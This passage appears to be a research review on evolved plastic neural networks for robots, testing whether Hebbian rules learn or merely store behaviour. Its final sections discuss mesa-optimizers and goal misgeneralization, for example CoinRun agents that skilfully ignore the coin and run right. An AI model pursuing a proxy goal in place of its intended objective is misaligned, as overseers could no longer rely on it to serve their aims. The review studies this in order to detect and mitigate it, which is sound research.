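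The difference between the two kinds of network was clearer when the robots were damaged. Halfway through a run, each square had a 50% chance of breaking and no longer responding to the network. Plastic robots did better in all six combinations. Ferigo and colleagues had evolved these controllers with the same kind of random damage, so the outer optimizer had scored many examples of it. The damage was unforeseen, as they call it, only in that the robot couldn't know which squares would break. In the quadruped's third body, by contrast, the damaged leg itself was new. Evolving with damage is closer to what Najarro and Risi recommended, and it worked more reliably.

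The meta-review of Najarro and Risi's paper, a summary of the reviewers' opinions, had called for a study of why the method works. Ferigo and colleagues began to study this with a stricter version of the freezing test. They saved a robot's weights every second, then ran a new 60-second trial on new hills with each set of weights fixed. They reasoned that a robot that had really learned to walk should still walk after learning stops. The biped passed with weights saved after about 10 seconds, and the worm with weights saved after about 5.

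The weights kept growing throughout the lifetime, some into the hundreds, and the neurons' activities were near −1 or 1. Frozen weights could still work because a neuron with a huge total input responds only to the sign of that total, so doubling all the weights into it hardly changes its output.

The group then evolved robots with a normalized rule, which divides the weights into each neuron by their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares) after every step. These robots were at least as fast as the others, and the worm was significantly faster. But no matter when the experimenters froze the weights, the robots hardly moved afterward. Their neurons' activity had been cycling in time with the gait, about every 1.5 seconds in the biped and every 2 seconds in the worm, and the changing weights helped drive the legs. This was not learning by the group's own definition, but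 the score used during evolution did not distinguish it from learning.

This also helps explain why the quadruped succeeded in its freezing test, since Najarro and Risi normalized only the car's weights and left the quadruped's unbounded too.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers had objected that there were too many rules and suggested sharing them between connections. Ferigo and colleagues tested four ways of sharing, and three failed. In the fourth, all connections into a neuron used one rule, as in Floreano and Urzelai's robots. This version evolved to a stable level of performance but still did worse than separate rules for each connection.

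### Physical robots with legs

A controller evolved in simulation often fails on a real robot, because no simulator reproduces friction, motor strength and mass distribution exactly. Engineers usually prepare for this by randomly varying these properties during training. Urzelai and Floreano had moved their plastic networks to real robots without this variation, but those robots had wheels and few moving parts.

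Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) attempted the same with legged robots in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used a robot resembling a dung beetle, with 18 controlled joints, and one resembling a gecko, with 16. "Zero-shot" means that the robots got no further training after the transfer. During evolution, the researchers kept the terrain, masses, joints and friction fixed and damaged no legs.

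For the beetle-like robot, the new condition was the physical world. It walked at about 7 centimetres per second with the plastic network but barely moved with a static network or an LSTM. The LSTM is a valuable control because it can adapt through its recurrent activity. The soft-robot study had no comparable control.

The gecko-like robot had further changes to deal with:

| Condition | New to the outer optimizer | Speed (cm/s) |
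|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | The physical robot | 12 |
| Uneven blocks | The physical robot and the terrain | 6 |
| One or two damaged legs | The physical robot and the damage | 4 to 5 |

The robot kept roughly 40% of its speed with damaged legs, about the same share as Najarro and Risi's quadruped kept on its third body. But the gecko results are for the plastic network only. A low robot with several legs may be able to drag itself along after losing the use of one, whatever controls it. Without a static network on the same damaged body, it's hard to tell how much of the remaining speed came from plasticity. The beetle results are better evidence because they include a static network for comparison, although they cover a smaller change.

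Leung and colleagues found it important to keep the weights in bounds, and compared two ways to do it. Max normalization, which helped on HalfCheetah, divides each weight by the largest one, so weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Standardization subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the same weights become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Standardization can therefore change a weight's sign as well as its size, as it does here when the weakest positive weight becomes strongly negative.

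### The damaged leg again, with more runs

Dittrich and colleagues, whose work on max normalization came up earlier, also compared plastic networks with a wider range of alternatives. Their scores on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, were:

| Controller | Outer optimizer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Evolution strategy | 3,497 ± 383 |
| Static weights, recurrent (GRU) | Evolution strategy | 4,455 ± 414 |
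| Plastic, weights change at every step | Evolution strategy | 6,385 ± 602 |
| Plastic, weights change at every fourth step | Evolution strategy | 7,394 ± 302 |
| Static, 16 hidden neurons | PPO | 3,723 ± 1,842 |
| Static, 128 hidden neurons | PPO | 9,645 ± 1,084 |

The GRU is a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The first four controllers had nearly the same number of evolved parameters, and the plastic networks clearly did best among them. A larger static network trained by gradient descent did even better, as it did on Walker2D, another two-legged robot. On Swimmer, one of the simpler tasks, the gradient-trained network scored only about 136, compared with about 364 for the plastic networks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the gradient-trained network and the best evolved static networks scored about the same as the best plastic ones.

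The fourth controller in the table also fed its rule activity averaged over the last ten steps, which changed how the weights behaved. In the version that updated at every step, the weights oscillated in time with the runner's gait, and pausing the updates left the runner unable to move, as in the normalized soft robots. In the slower version, the weights soon settled, and a pause had little effect. When the researchers hung a 50-kilogram pendulum in the runner's path, an obstacle absent during evolution, the collision caused a burst of weight changes. The runner recovered its gait, and its weights returned to almost the same values as before.

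Evolution does not always find a working rule. Dittrich and colleagues ran evolution 60 times for a simulated version of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, and 13 of the runs produced no stable walk.

The researchers then repeated the damaged-leg test on a simulated quadruped by severely shortening the lower part of one leg. During evolution, they scored performance on three bodies: one intact, one with a damaged front right leg, and one with a damaged front left leg. The new bodies had damage to the rear left or rear right leg. Because evolution had included damage to both front legs, the new damage was no longer a left-right mirror image of familiar damage. They ran each method from 15 random starts and tested every result 30 times on each body.

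The results followed the same pattern as in 2020. The static networks trained with PPO did significantly better on the three familiar bodies, while the plastic networks did better on both new ones. The plastic networks' scores also differed less between familiar and new bodies. The weights oscillated in all the plastic networks, even those with the slow, averaged updates that had let the weights settle on HalfCheetah.

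This result supports the pattern more firmly than Najarro and Risi's single run, but it isolates the effect of plasticity less well. Najarro and Risi used the same evolution strategy to train their static and plastic networks. Here, PPO trained the static networks on 1 billion steps of simulated experience, while a different outer optimizer trained the plastic ones on 6 billion. PPO may have fitted its networks more tightly to the three familiar bodies, and static networks that evolution had tuned less precisely might also have lost less performance on the new ones.

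## Whether an evolved rule learns or stores a behaviour, from 2020

Najarro and Risi's evolution strategy tuned a separate rule for each of a robot's 12,288 connections. With these rules, the robot starts every lifetime with random weights and is soon walking, so it appears to learn to walk. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) questioned whether rules this specific are a way of learning. They suspected that evolution can fit each rule to its place in the network until the rules together encode one particular controller.

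### How a rule can store a weight

The ABCD rule leaves room for this. Adding up its changes over T steps gives

w_T = w_0 + η × Σ (A × x × y + B × x + C × y) + η × T × D

where w_0 is the random starting weight and the sum runs over the activities at each step. The last part, η × T × D, contains no activity. If η × D is 0.01, this part moves the weight by 0.3 in 30 steps, whatever the robot senses. The largest possible starting weight is 0.1, so the random start already matters little by then. On a connection where η × D is −0.01, the weight moves by −0.3 instead. Evolution could therefore write a complete set of weights into the 12,288 D coefficients, and the rules would copy it into the network at the start of each lifetime.

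The other terms can store weights too. A sensor that reads about 0.5 whenever the robot is upright adds roughly η × B × 0.5 at every step, which works like a second constant. Activity that swings evenly around zero, as it may when the legs move back and forth, adds little through B and C over a full stride. The constant parts keep adding up, and the quadruped's network doesn't limit the size of its weights.

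These numbers are only an illustration, since the actual η × D may be smaller or may largely cancel against the other terms. Najarro and Risi show that the evolved coefficients follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but the coefficients alone don't determine how D compares with the A, B and C terms, which also depend on the activities. They describe D as a bias that makes a connection more excitatory or inhibitory. Pedersen (2023), in *Bio-Inspired Approaches to Adaptive Artificial Agents*, suggests that D could be seen as giving the network a starting point, so that evolution finds both initial weights and a way of changing them.

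When Najarro and Risi zeroed the weights, the pattern of weights looked much as before after ten steps. The constant term D alone would have restored the signs of the weights in that time but not their sizes, because it rebuilds a weight only as fast as it first built it. With η × D at 0.01, this term would add 3 to a weight over 300 steps, but only 0.1 in the ten steps after zeroing. If the sizes had also returned, something other than D must have restored them.

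An experimenter could record the four parts of every weight change over a lifetime and compare their totals directly. They could also build the weights from the D terms alone, freeze them, and put them into the robot. If the robot walked, the rules had stored the gait. Another test would be to let the weights form while the network received recorded sensor readings from a different body. If the robot then walked just as well with those weights, its own experience had contributed little.

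### Longer legs and slippery roads

Palm and colleagues first repeated the 2020 experiments with new code. The plastic networks again reached high scores, within 300 generations on the car task and 500 on the quadruped.

The researchers then tested the quadruped on a wider range of bodies. The evolution strategy scored each network on four bodies: the standard one, one with a damaged left front leg, one with a damaged right front leg, and one with rear legs 50% longer than standard. The new body had front legs 50% longer than standard. The researchers also evolved an LSTM for comparison.

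| Network | Average distance on the four familiar bodies | Distance with long front legs | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,368 | 202 ± 174 | 15% |
| LSTM | 1,129 | 314 ± 115 | 28% |
| Plastic | 938 | 364 ± 131 | 39% |

As in 2020, the ranking on the new body is the reverse of the ranking on the familiar ones. But the LSTM came close to the plastic network without changing its weights, so much of the plastic network's advantage over the static one may come from having some kind of memory rather than from plasticity in particular. The margins are also wide, and they reflect variation across 100 test trials, not across repeated evolutionary runs.

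The variations on the car task were half or twice the usual road friction and a constant force pushing the car west or east. All three kinds of network coped, even when the variation had been left out of evolution, which surprised the researchers. On the standard road, the static network scored 784 and the plastic one 674. The plastic network led only on the low-friction road, where it scored 552, against 491 for the static network and 375 for the LSTM, and each score had a margin of around 200. Success in a new condition is therefore weak evidence of learning unless a fixed controller fails in that condition.

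Palm and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when connections have to share rules. They took the idea from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who pointed out that an animal's genome is far too small to specify every connection in its brain. He called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it favours general rules. If the same holds for artificial networks, a robot with few rules should adapt better, because evolution cannot tailor a rule to each connection.

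Evolution adjusted the probability that each connection would pick each rule from a menu. This failed with menus of 384, 192, 96 and 48 rules, as did using a single rule for the whole network. On the standard body, these robots moved between −1 and 3 units on average, while the plastic robot with a separate rule for each connection walked 928.

This failure is little evidence about the bottleneck, because the search never found a working robot to test. Evolution can't select the connections that should follow a rule until the rule is useful, but improving the rule requires suitable connections to follow it already. The selection probabilities stayed almost equal. A smaller learning rate, a choice of 16 rules and a wider spread of initial rules made no difference. Assigning the rules at random helped somewhat. The Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's step separately, raised the distance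 to 555 ± 89.

Limiting the number of rules did not shrink the genome either. With 384 rules and 12,288 connections, evolution had to set about 4.7 million selection parameters, far more than the 61,440 coefficients the method was meant to improve on. Palm and colleagues acknowledged that they were limiting only the number of rules, not the amount of inherited information.

### Merging similar rules

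Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, got around this circular problem by evolving separate rules first and merging them later:

1. Evolve one ABCD rule per connection for 600 generations.
2. Sort the 12,288 rules into 6,144 groups with similar coefficients, using a standard clustering method, and replace each group by its average.
3. Evolve the smaller set for 200 generations.
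4. Repeat the merging and evolving until 384 rules remain, after 1,600 generations in total.

They also continued to evolve each intermediate set until it reached 1,600 generations, so that every set had the same amount of search. Performance dropped right after each merger but soon recovered.

The quadruped had only its standard body during evolution. For the tests, Pedersen and Risi shortened the lower part of one or two legs from 0.4 to between 0.39 and 0.35. Combining five lengths with six choices of legs gave 30 new bodies. The changes shortened the lower leg by at most an eighth, but they badly disrupted some networks.

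| Network | Evolved parameters | Score on the standard body | Score on the 30 new bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 12,288 | 3,513 ± 221 | 2,095 ± 442 |
| Small static | 1,536 | 3,040 ± 170 | 923 ± 387 |
| Static, evolved with mild input noise | 12,288 | 3,283 ± 213 | 2,172 ± 395 |
| Static, evolved with stronger input noise | 12,288 | 3,020 ± 126 | 2,256 ± 226 |
| Plastic, one rule per connection | 61,440 | 2,528 ± 52 | 2,173 ± 126 |
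| Plastic, merged to 1,536 rules | 7,680 | 2,631 ± 27 | 2,323 ± 90 |
| Plastic, merged to 384 rules | 1,920 | 2,516 ± 44 | 2,267 ± 186 |
| Plastic, 500 rules from the start | 2,500 | 2,185 ± 92 | 1,931 ± 90 |
| Plastic, no D term or learning rate | 36,864 | 1,731 ± 158 | 1,462 ± 206 |

The margins here cover five separate evolutionary runs for each kind of network. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the robot earned points for both distance and staying upright on the standard body, but only for distance on the new bodies. Dividing 2,267 by 2,516 therefore doesn't show that the network with 384 rules kept 90% of its performance.

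Merging the rules did no harm, which is remarkable given that an average of 32 connections shared each rule. It is less certain that merging made the robots more robust. All five merged sets averaged higher on the new bodies than the network with separate rules, but the 384-rule network's 94-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs. A smaller genome did not help by itself, since the small static network had even fewer parameters and performed worst.

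The static networks evolved with noisy inputs most weaken the case for plasticity. With the stronger noise, they did as well on the new bodies as the network with 384 rules, and better on the standard one. Pedersen and Risi point out that the experimenter has to find the right amount of noise. Still, a network with fixed weights can't learn a new gait for a shorter leg, and it scored about the same, so scores on the 30 bodies don't show whether a robot is learning or using a robust stored gait. Static networks evolved without noise coped with the smallest changes but got worse quickly as the legs got shorter, so a test with larger changes might have distinguished learning from a stored gait.

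Removing the D term lowered the score by about a third in both columns. This fits the idea that the constants store part of the gait, and Pedersen and Risi conclude that the constant terms provide stability that the task requires. However, they removed the learning rate at the same time. In principle, this doesn't restrict the rule, because A, B and C can absorb the learning rate, but it changes the search. The coefficients and learning rates started with values of around 0.1, so removing the learning rate made the first weight changes roughly ten times larger. The robots also still walked a considerable distance without any D term, so stored constants do not fully explain the gait.

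Some of the most widely used rules in each merged set barely changed their weights. Some pushed weights almost entirely in one direction, as a rule with a dominant constant would. Others made both positive and negative changes, which a constant term alone can't do, so activity must have influenced those changes. Two connections that share a rule of this last kind can end up with very different weights.

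When connections share rules, evolution can also store information in the assignment of connections to rules. Specifying one of 384 groups for each of 12,288 connections can take up to 105,000 bits, more than the 1,920 coefficients themselves take at ordinary computer precision. With 384 different values of D to assign freely among the connections, evolution could still record a fairly detailed set of weights. The network that had 500 rules from the start limits this, because its connections were assigned to rules at random. It did somewhat worse on average but was the least likely to fail disastrously on a new body. Evolution could still adjust the 500 rules to suit that particular random assignment.

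### Rules that work in any wiring

Changing the wiring in every lifetime makes this kind of storage much harder. In *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2024) rewired networks of 32 neurons at the start of each lifetime, removing half of the possible connections at random and giving the rest random weights. No evolved parameter belonged to a particular connection, so evolution had no fixed place to store a weight.

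The rules were more complicated than ABCD rules. Each activity and each weight was a list of four numbers, and a small recurrent network updated each weight using the activities of the two neurons it connected and the latest reward. There were three such rules, one each for connections from input, hidden and output neurons. The rules and the neurons' settings had 565 evolved parameters in total.

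Sharing rules so widely creates a problem that Pedersen and colleagues call the symmetry dilemma. If two neurons receive the same inputs through connections with the same rule, their weights tend to become alike. Their activities then become alike, which makes the weights even more similar, until the two neurons are redundant. Random gaps in the wiring counteract this by giving neurons different inputs. Evolution made no progress without the gaps, and only a little with a single rule for all connections.

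During evolution, the same rules were scored on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-jointed arm, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The tasks have different numbers of inputs and two or three possible actions. A lifetime was eight attempts at one task, and the weights carried over from each attempt to the next. The eighth attempt counted eight times as much as the first, which rewarded improvement.

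The scores tended to rise over the eight attempts. They also held up when the experimenters shuffled the inputs and outputs at the start of a lifetime, although evolution had never included such shuffling. The shuffle determines which output pushes the cart to the left, so a new network has to learn this by acting. This is much stronger evidence of learning than recovery from a damaged leg, since no stored controller would fit every shuffle.

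Pedersen and colleagues then evolved the same kind of network with a single wiring throughout. It scored well with that wiring and far worse with any other. Its rules had the same number of parameters as before, were shared just as widely and also received the reward, but evolution had adapted them to one particular network. A small set of shared rules therefore doesn't guarantee a general way of learning, and varying the wiring during evolution made the difference here. Chalmers's single shared rule had likewise needed about ten tasks to become general.

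The evidence covers only the three tasks used in evolution. The rules could still contain much information about these tasks, such as what a successful attempt looks like, and the changes they make during a lifetime could mainly fit that information to the network's wiring. The networks may also lose flexibility. Pedersen notes in his thesis that an earlier version, once settled into a working arrangement, may not readily adjust if the inputs are shuffled again.

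### A portable rule that stores its results

A rule can work in many different networks without learning anything during a network's lifetime. Barot, Berenberg and Khajehabdollahi (2026), in *Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA*, trained such a rule to build networks that classify images. The rule starts from random weights and changes each weight ten times, using the weights of neighbouring connections and a short memory attached to each one. Gradient descent adjusts the rule based on how well the finished network classifies images.

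After training on two or three architectures, the rule built working networks of sizes it had never produced. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons reached 97% accuracy, about the same as when gradient descent trained its weights directly. On a harder set of 100 image classes, the rule's networks reached up to 29.9% accuracy, compared with about 42% for direct training.

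The rule receives no images, labels or activities while it builds a network, so everything the network can do with digits must already be in the rule. Each connection's memory starts with a code for its position, which lets the rule produce different weights for different pixels even though every connection uses the same formula. Barot and colleagues compare the method to compression, in which a rule of about 126,000 parameters unpacks into a network of up to two million weights. They expect the method to generalize poorly to new tasks for the same reason.

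This is almost purely storage, although it might look like learning because the weights start at random, a local rule organizes them, and the result works in architectures not used in training. Random starting weights in the quadruped are no better evidence of learning. The distinction depends on whether the agent's experience determines its final weights.

### Rules written as formulas

If a rule is short enough to read, an experimenter can check what it could store. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) search for such rules in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*. Their method lists simple products of the quantities available near each layer of a network, such as its inputs, weights and outputs. Gradient descent then finds a coefficient for each product. The weighted sum of these products is a local error measure, which the layer changes its weights to reduce.

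In the classification test, the network saw only the middle row of pixels from each handwritten digit, with the sign of the whole row flipped at random to make the task harder. The outer optimizer used the digits 0 to 4. New random networks then used the finished rules to learn the digits 5 to 9, with labels supplied. They reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer left at its random values.

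The two largest terms of the last layer's rule are easy to interpret. One changes a weight in proportion to x × t, the sending neuron's activity times the correct output. The other amounts to the delta rule, x × (t − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct output. Chalmers's evolutionary search had found the delta rule 36 years earlier. The first layer's rule is less familiar and includes terms that depend on the second layer. Perin and colleagues think these terms may partly replace the error signal that backpropagation would send back.

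These rules cannot store a picture of a digit, because they consist of only 88 coefficients and a formula treats every pixel in the row alike. The network must therefore have learned to recognise a 7 from examples of sevens. The results are still modest, and a standard statistical summary of the images, used as a fixed first layer, did slightly better, at 68%. When the researchers doubled the number of neurons in the first layer, the rules worked only in part and became less stable, so the coefficients contain something specific to the original network's size.

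The digit tasks and the shuffled control tasks clearly required learning because inherited weights could not have solved them. Najarro and Risi's quadruped never faced such a test. Its wiring and the order of its inputs and outputs were the same in every lifetime, and each rule belonged to one connection. If an experimenter swapped two of its motor outputs, the rules evolved for one joint would control another. There is little reason to expect the robot to recover, since it receives no reward that could indicate which output moves which joint. However, its ability to walk with an unfamiliar damaged body suggests that sensory activity shapes its weights to some extent. The most likely explanation is that the rules store much of a gait and the activity-dependent terms adjust it to the body, but the proportions have not been measured.

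## Whether the agents pursue the outer objective in novel conditions

Knowing whether an agent learns or inherits its behaviour is not enough to tell what the agent pursues, or whether it still pursues the outer objective when conditions change.

The usual framing of this question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer", and its internal objective may differ from the outer one.

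*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a simple example in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically in these mazes, so the outer optimizer doesn't favor either. They would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

More informative training doesn't always help, because the outer optimizer selects agents by their behaviour. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the score is how long the lamp stays lit. The delay before the score rises is evidence that the score rewards light rather than button presses. But an agent that likes pressing buttons presses just as often as one that likes light, and both get the same score.

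Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect agents to pursue a proxy, a goal that correlated with the outer objective during training. An agent that pursued the outer objective directly would have to work out during its lifetime what serves it. The outer optimizer can make this reasoning unnecessary by building in a simpler goal. They illustrate this with a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realize that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A proxy is useful in this way only if its link to the objective is stable, and they caution that the analogy with evolution may not survive close scrutiny.

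Hubinger and colleagues thought that research on networks that learn within an episode came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing machine learning research. Most of the plastic networks described so far still don't meet their definition, because a Hebbian rule changes weights by a formula and doesn't compare alternatives. The simulated bees in Niv and colleagues' study come closer, because they store an estimate of each colour's nectar and use it to choose flowers. But an agent's behaviour can reveal a wrong goal even if the agent contains no optimizer.

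### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The researchers used PPO to train static networks on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

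This is goal misgeneralization, apparently with moving right as the proxy. To check which proxy the agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through, so the agents were not seeking the wall. But the part of the system that predicts reward gave its highest values at the wall, so it and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same training.

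The example has become standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it. Later work has mostly studied when agents pursue a proxy instead of the intended objective. A little variety in the training levels can be enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

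Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than a set amount of true reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. A search that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may settle on that agent. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, so it doesn't conflict with the improvement from 2% of random coins.

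One remedy for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a goal other than the intended objective in new conditions, is to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent is pursuing another goal, those will be levels where that goal and the objective require different behavior. In theory this method rules out goal misgeneralization, but in experiments it reduced the problem and did not always eliminate it. The experimenter must also be able to build such levels and score them correctly.

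Agents' choices between unfamiliar objects are also fairly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most of them on two such objects in turn. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Scores fitted to each agent's choices, one per object, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

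It is harder to predict which feature will become the proxy. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Three reasons for a lower score

The CoinRun result is convincing evidence that the agents had a different goal because they did something else well. A lower score alone would not have shown this, since an agent can score badly in a novel condition for other reasons.

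An agent that scores poorly in a new condition may have lost the skill to do the task, rather than be pursuing a proxy for the objective. An experimenter can check this by keeping the new condition but making the proxy and the objective coincide again, for example by returning the coin to the end of an unfamiliar level. If the score recovers, the agent still had the skill.

An agent may fail to pursue the outer objective in novel conditions because it lacks information about that objective. An experimenter can test for this by comparing the agent's inputs under two different objectives. If the inputs are the same under both, no agent could adjust to the difference, however well it learns.

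The agent may also pursue a proxy. Experimenters can detect this by moving the proxy away from the objective and checking whether the agent competently follows the proxy. The last two reasons can overlap. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, but its weights were fixed and it received no reward as an input, so it could not learn during the game that the coin was the objective.

Langosco and colleagues also checked for skill by calculating, from an agent's path across a grid, the probability that it was heading for some square rather than following a fixed set of responses with no goal. The probability was above 99.9% for a policy that kept going to the goal's old square, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting square changed. The method works on a small grid but quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, because it requires considering every goal the agent might have.

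A raw success rate can also overstate how much an agent pursues the objective. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level. The paper attributes the small difference to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Urzelai and Floreano's robot, which turned on the spot when the lamp went out, shows how the three reasons apply to a plastic network. The robot had gone to the switch before, its camera could see the stripe that marked the switch, and it wasn't heading anywhere else. A habit without a goal explains the turning better than a rival goal does, and this habit kept the robot from using a skill it had shown a moment earlier.

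### What the plasticity experiments tested

The table applies the same questions to the main experiments with plastic networks.

| Experiment | What was novel | Could the agent sense reward? | Did a proxy and the objective come apart? | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urzelai and Floreano | Dark walls, other robots, moved switch | No | No | Much of the skill carried over |
| Niv and colleagues | Flower colours with equal average nectar | Yes, as nectar | Partly: the reliable colour was no longer richer | Fast learning biased the choices; no sign of a goal other than nectar |
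| Soltoggio and colleagues | Nothing: the reward also moved during evolution | Yes | No | Agents followed a signal that matched the score |
| Miconi and colleagues, maze | Nothing: training covered reward squares all over the maze | Yes | No | The same |
| Miconi, withheld task | The rule that links stimuli to answers | Yes | No | Agents learned a new task from familiar feedback |
| Najarro and Risi | Damage to the other front leg | No | No | Some skill carried over; goals untested |
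| Palm and colleagues | Longer front legs | No | No | The same, and a network with memory did nearly as well |
| Pedersen and Risi | Shorter lower legs | No | No | Skill carried over, as it did in static networks evolved with noise |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Shuffled inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Agents learned which action does what |

Only Niv and colleagues' bees faced anything like a choice between the objective and something that had correlated with it during evolution. They could have preferred reliable flowers because reliability was a proxy for richness, but bees that evolved without risk showed the same preference, which suggests that the learning rate caused it instead.

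The robot experiments used distance as the score on every body, old or new. None of the new bodies was "distinguishing", in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, because a robot pursuing distance, a robot pursuing leg-swinging and a robot with no goal could all have produced the same results. So neither the robots' success on new bodies nor their lower scores there is evidence about whether they pursue the experimenters' objective.

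### What a rule can follow

Some of the answers follow from what the agent can sense, without an experiment. A robot that has no reward input and starts from the same weights makes the same movements whether the experimenter scores distance or stillness. It could respond to a change of objective only if something it can sense also changed, such as a light that had marked the new objective during evolution.

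A rule that does receive reward can respond, but to the reward signal rather than the experimenter's score. Suppose that a T-maze agent receives a reward input of 1 in the left arm and 0.2 in the right, while the experimenter secretly scores the right arm higher. If the agent learns as it did during evolution, it will keep going left. In all the experiments in the table where agents sensed reward, the signal matched the score or nearly matched it. The agents' success therefore shows that they could follow the signal, but not what they would do if it were wrong.

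The evolved rule can also contain assumptions about the signal. *Evolving to learn* (2020) describes a search for plasticity rules in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. One rule it found is

Δw = η × (R − 1) × E

where R is the reward and E is an eligibility trace. If a correct answer earns 1, the weights stay put after it, and they change only after a worse result. But if the experimenter halved all the rewards, a correct answer would give R − 1 = −0.5, and the rule would weaken the very connections that had produced it. The agent would still be receiving accurate information about which answers were better.

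One way to close the gap is to give the agent the outer objective as its reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by rewarding each simulated creature in proportion to the copies of its genes in the population. When a creature dies, it receives a final reward for the copies expected to exist afterwards. A simulator can count these copies, but an animal has no sense organ that detects them, so any reward it learns from has to be a stand-in.

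Evolution might also make agents less dependent on reward. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that a population could begin by learning from reward alone. Mutations could then let other information influence learning, and selection would keep those that speed up the learning of useful behaviour. After many such changes, the agents would need little explicit reward. If that happened, they would presumably also become less able to follow a reward that changed.

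### An inherited reward signal

The case closest to an inherited goal comes from Pedersen's thesis, in work with Weiyi Zou and Sebastian Risi. A robot that learned from reward in a simulator may have no one to score it afterwards, so they evolved a small network to supply the reward instead. The learner was PPO rather than a plasticity rule. The search worked as follows:

1. An evolution strategy proposes the weights of an internal reward network.
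2. A policy network, which chooses the agent's actions, starts its lifetime with random weights. At intervals during the lifetime, PPO changes these weights.
3. At every step, the reward network receives what the agent senses and does, and puts out a single number. PPO trains the policy to collect as much of this internal reward as possible.
4. The environment's own reward, which the policy never receives, determines the reward network's score.

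Each agent inherits only the reward network, which stays fixed during its lifetime. Evolution therefore determines what the agent finds rewarding, and the agent learns its behaviour.

The first task was balancing a pole on a cart. The environment awards 1 point for every step until the pole falls, up to 200, which gives an untrained agent little information about how to improve. Evolution set the 225 weights of the reward network over 150 generations. In the successful episode that Pedersen plots, the internal reward was high when the pole was barely rotating and low when it was rotating fast. The internal reward therefore apparently favored keeping the pole still, which differs from the outer objective of keeping it upright.

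Over 100 training runs, policies that learned from this proxy improved faster than policies that learned from the environment's reward. They also improved faster at first when the pole was six times longer than during evolution, though both groups eventually reached similar scores. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues that explains why. An agent with limited experience often earns more true reward when it learns from a proxy. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a related framework that selects the reward function that leads to the highest expected fitness across many environments. An outer optimizer can therefore favour a proxy because the proxy improves the score, as well as because the optimizer can't distinguish it from the objective.

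The second task was landing a small rocket. Policies trained on either reward could reach scores above 200, but only those trained on the internal reward stayed there. After 400 episodes in the usual conditions, Pedersen switched on the strongest available wind for another 800. The agents with the internal reward did badly at first, then recovered most of their performance. Those that continued learning from the environment's reward did about as well as agents that had stopped learning. Some of this advantage arose because evolution gave good scores only to reward networks whose policies were still performing well at the end of 100,000 steps, which favoured signals that kept this particular learner stable.

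In the third task, which used a four-legged robot, evolution contributed less to the reward signal. The researchers first trained the reward network to copy the environment's reward, and evolution then adjusted the copy. They evolved one version with the standard body and another with a third leg of varying length, then shortened each leg in turn after the robot had learned to walk. The second version helped the robot recover better when the third leg changed, and in one test when the fourth leg gradually shrank. Otherwise, both versions worked about as well as the environment's own reward. A fixed inherited signal was therefore enough for the robot to learn new ways of walking.

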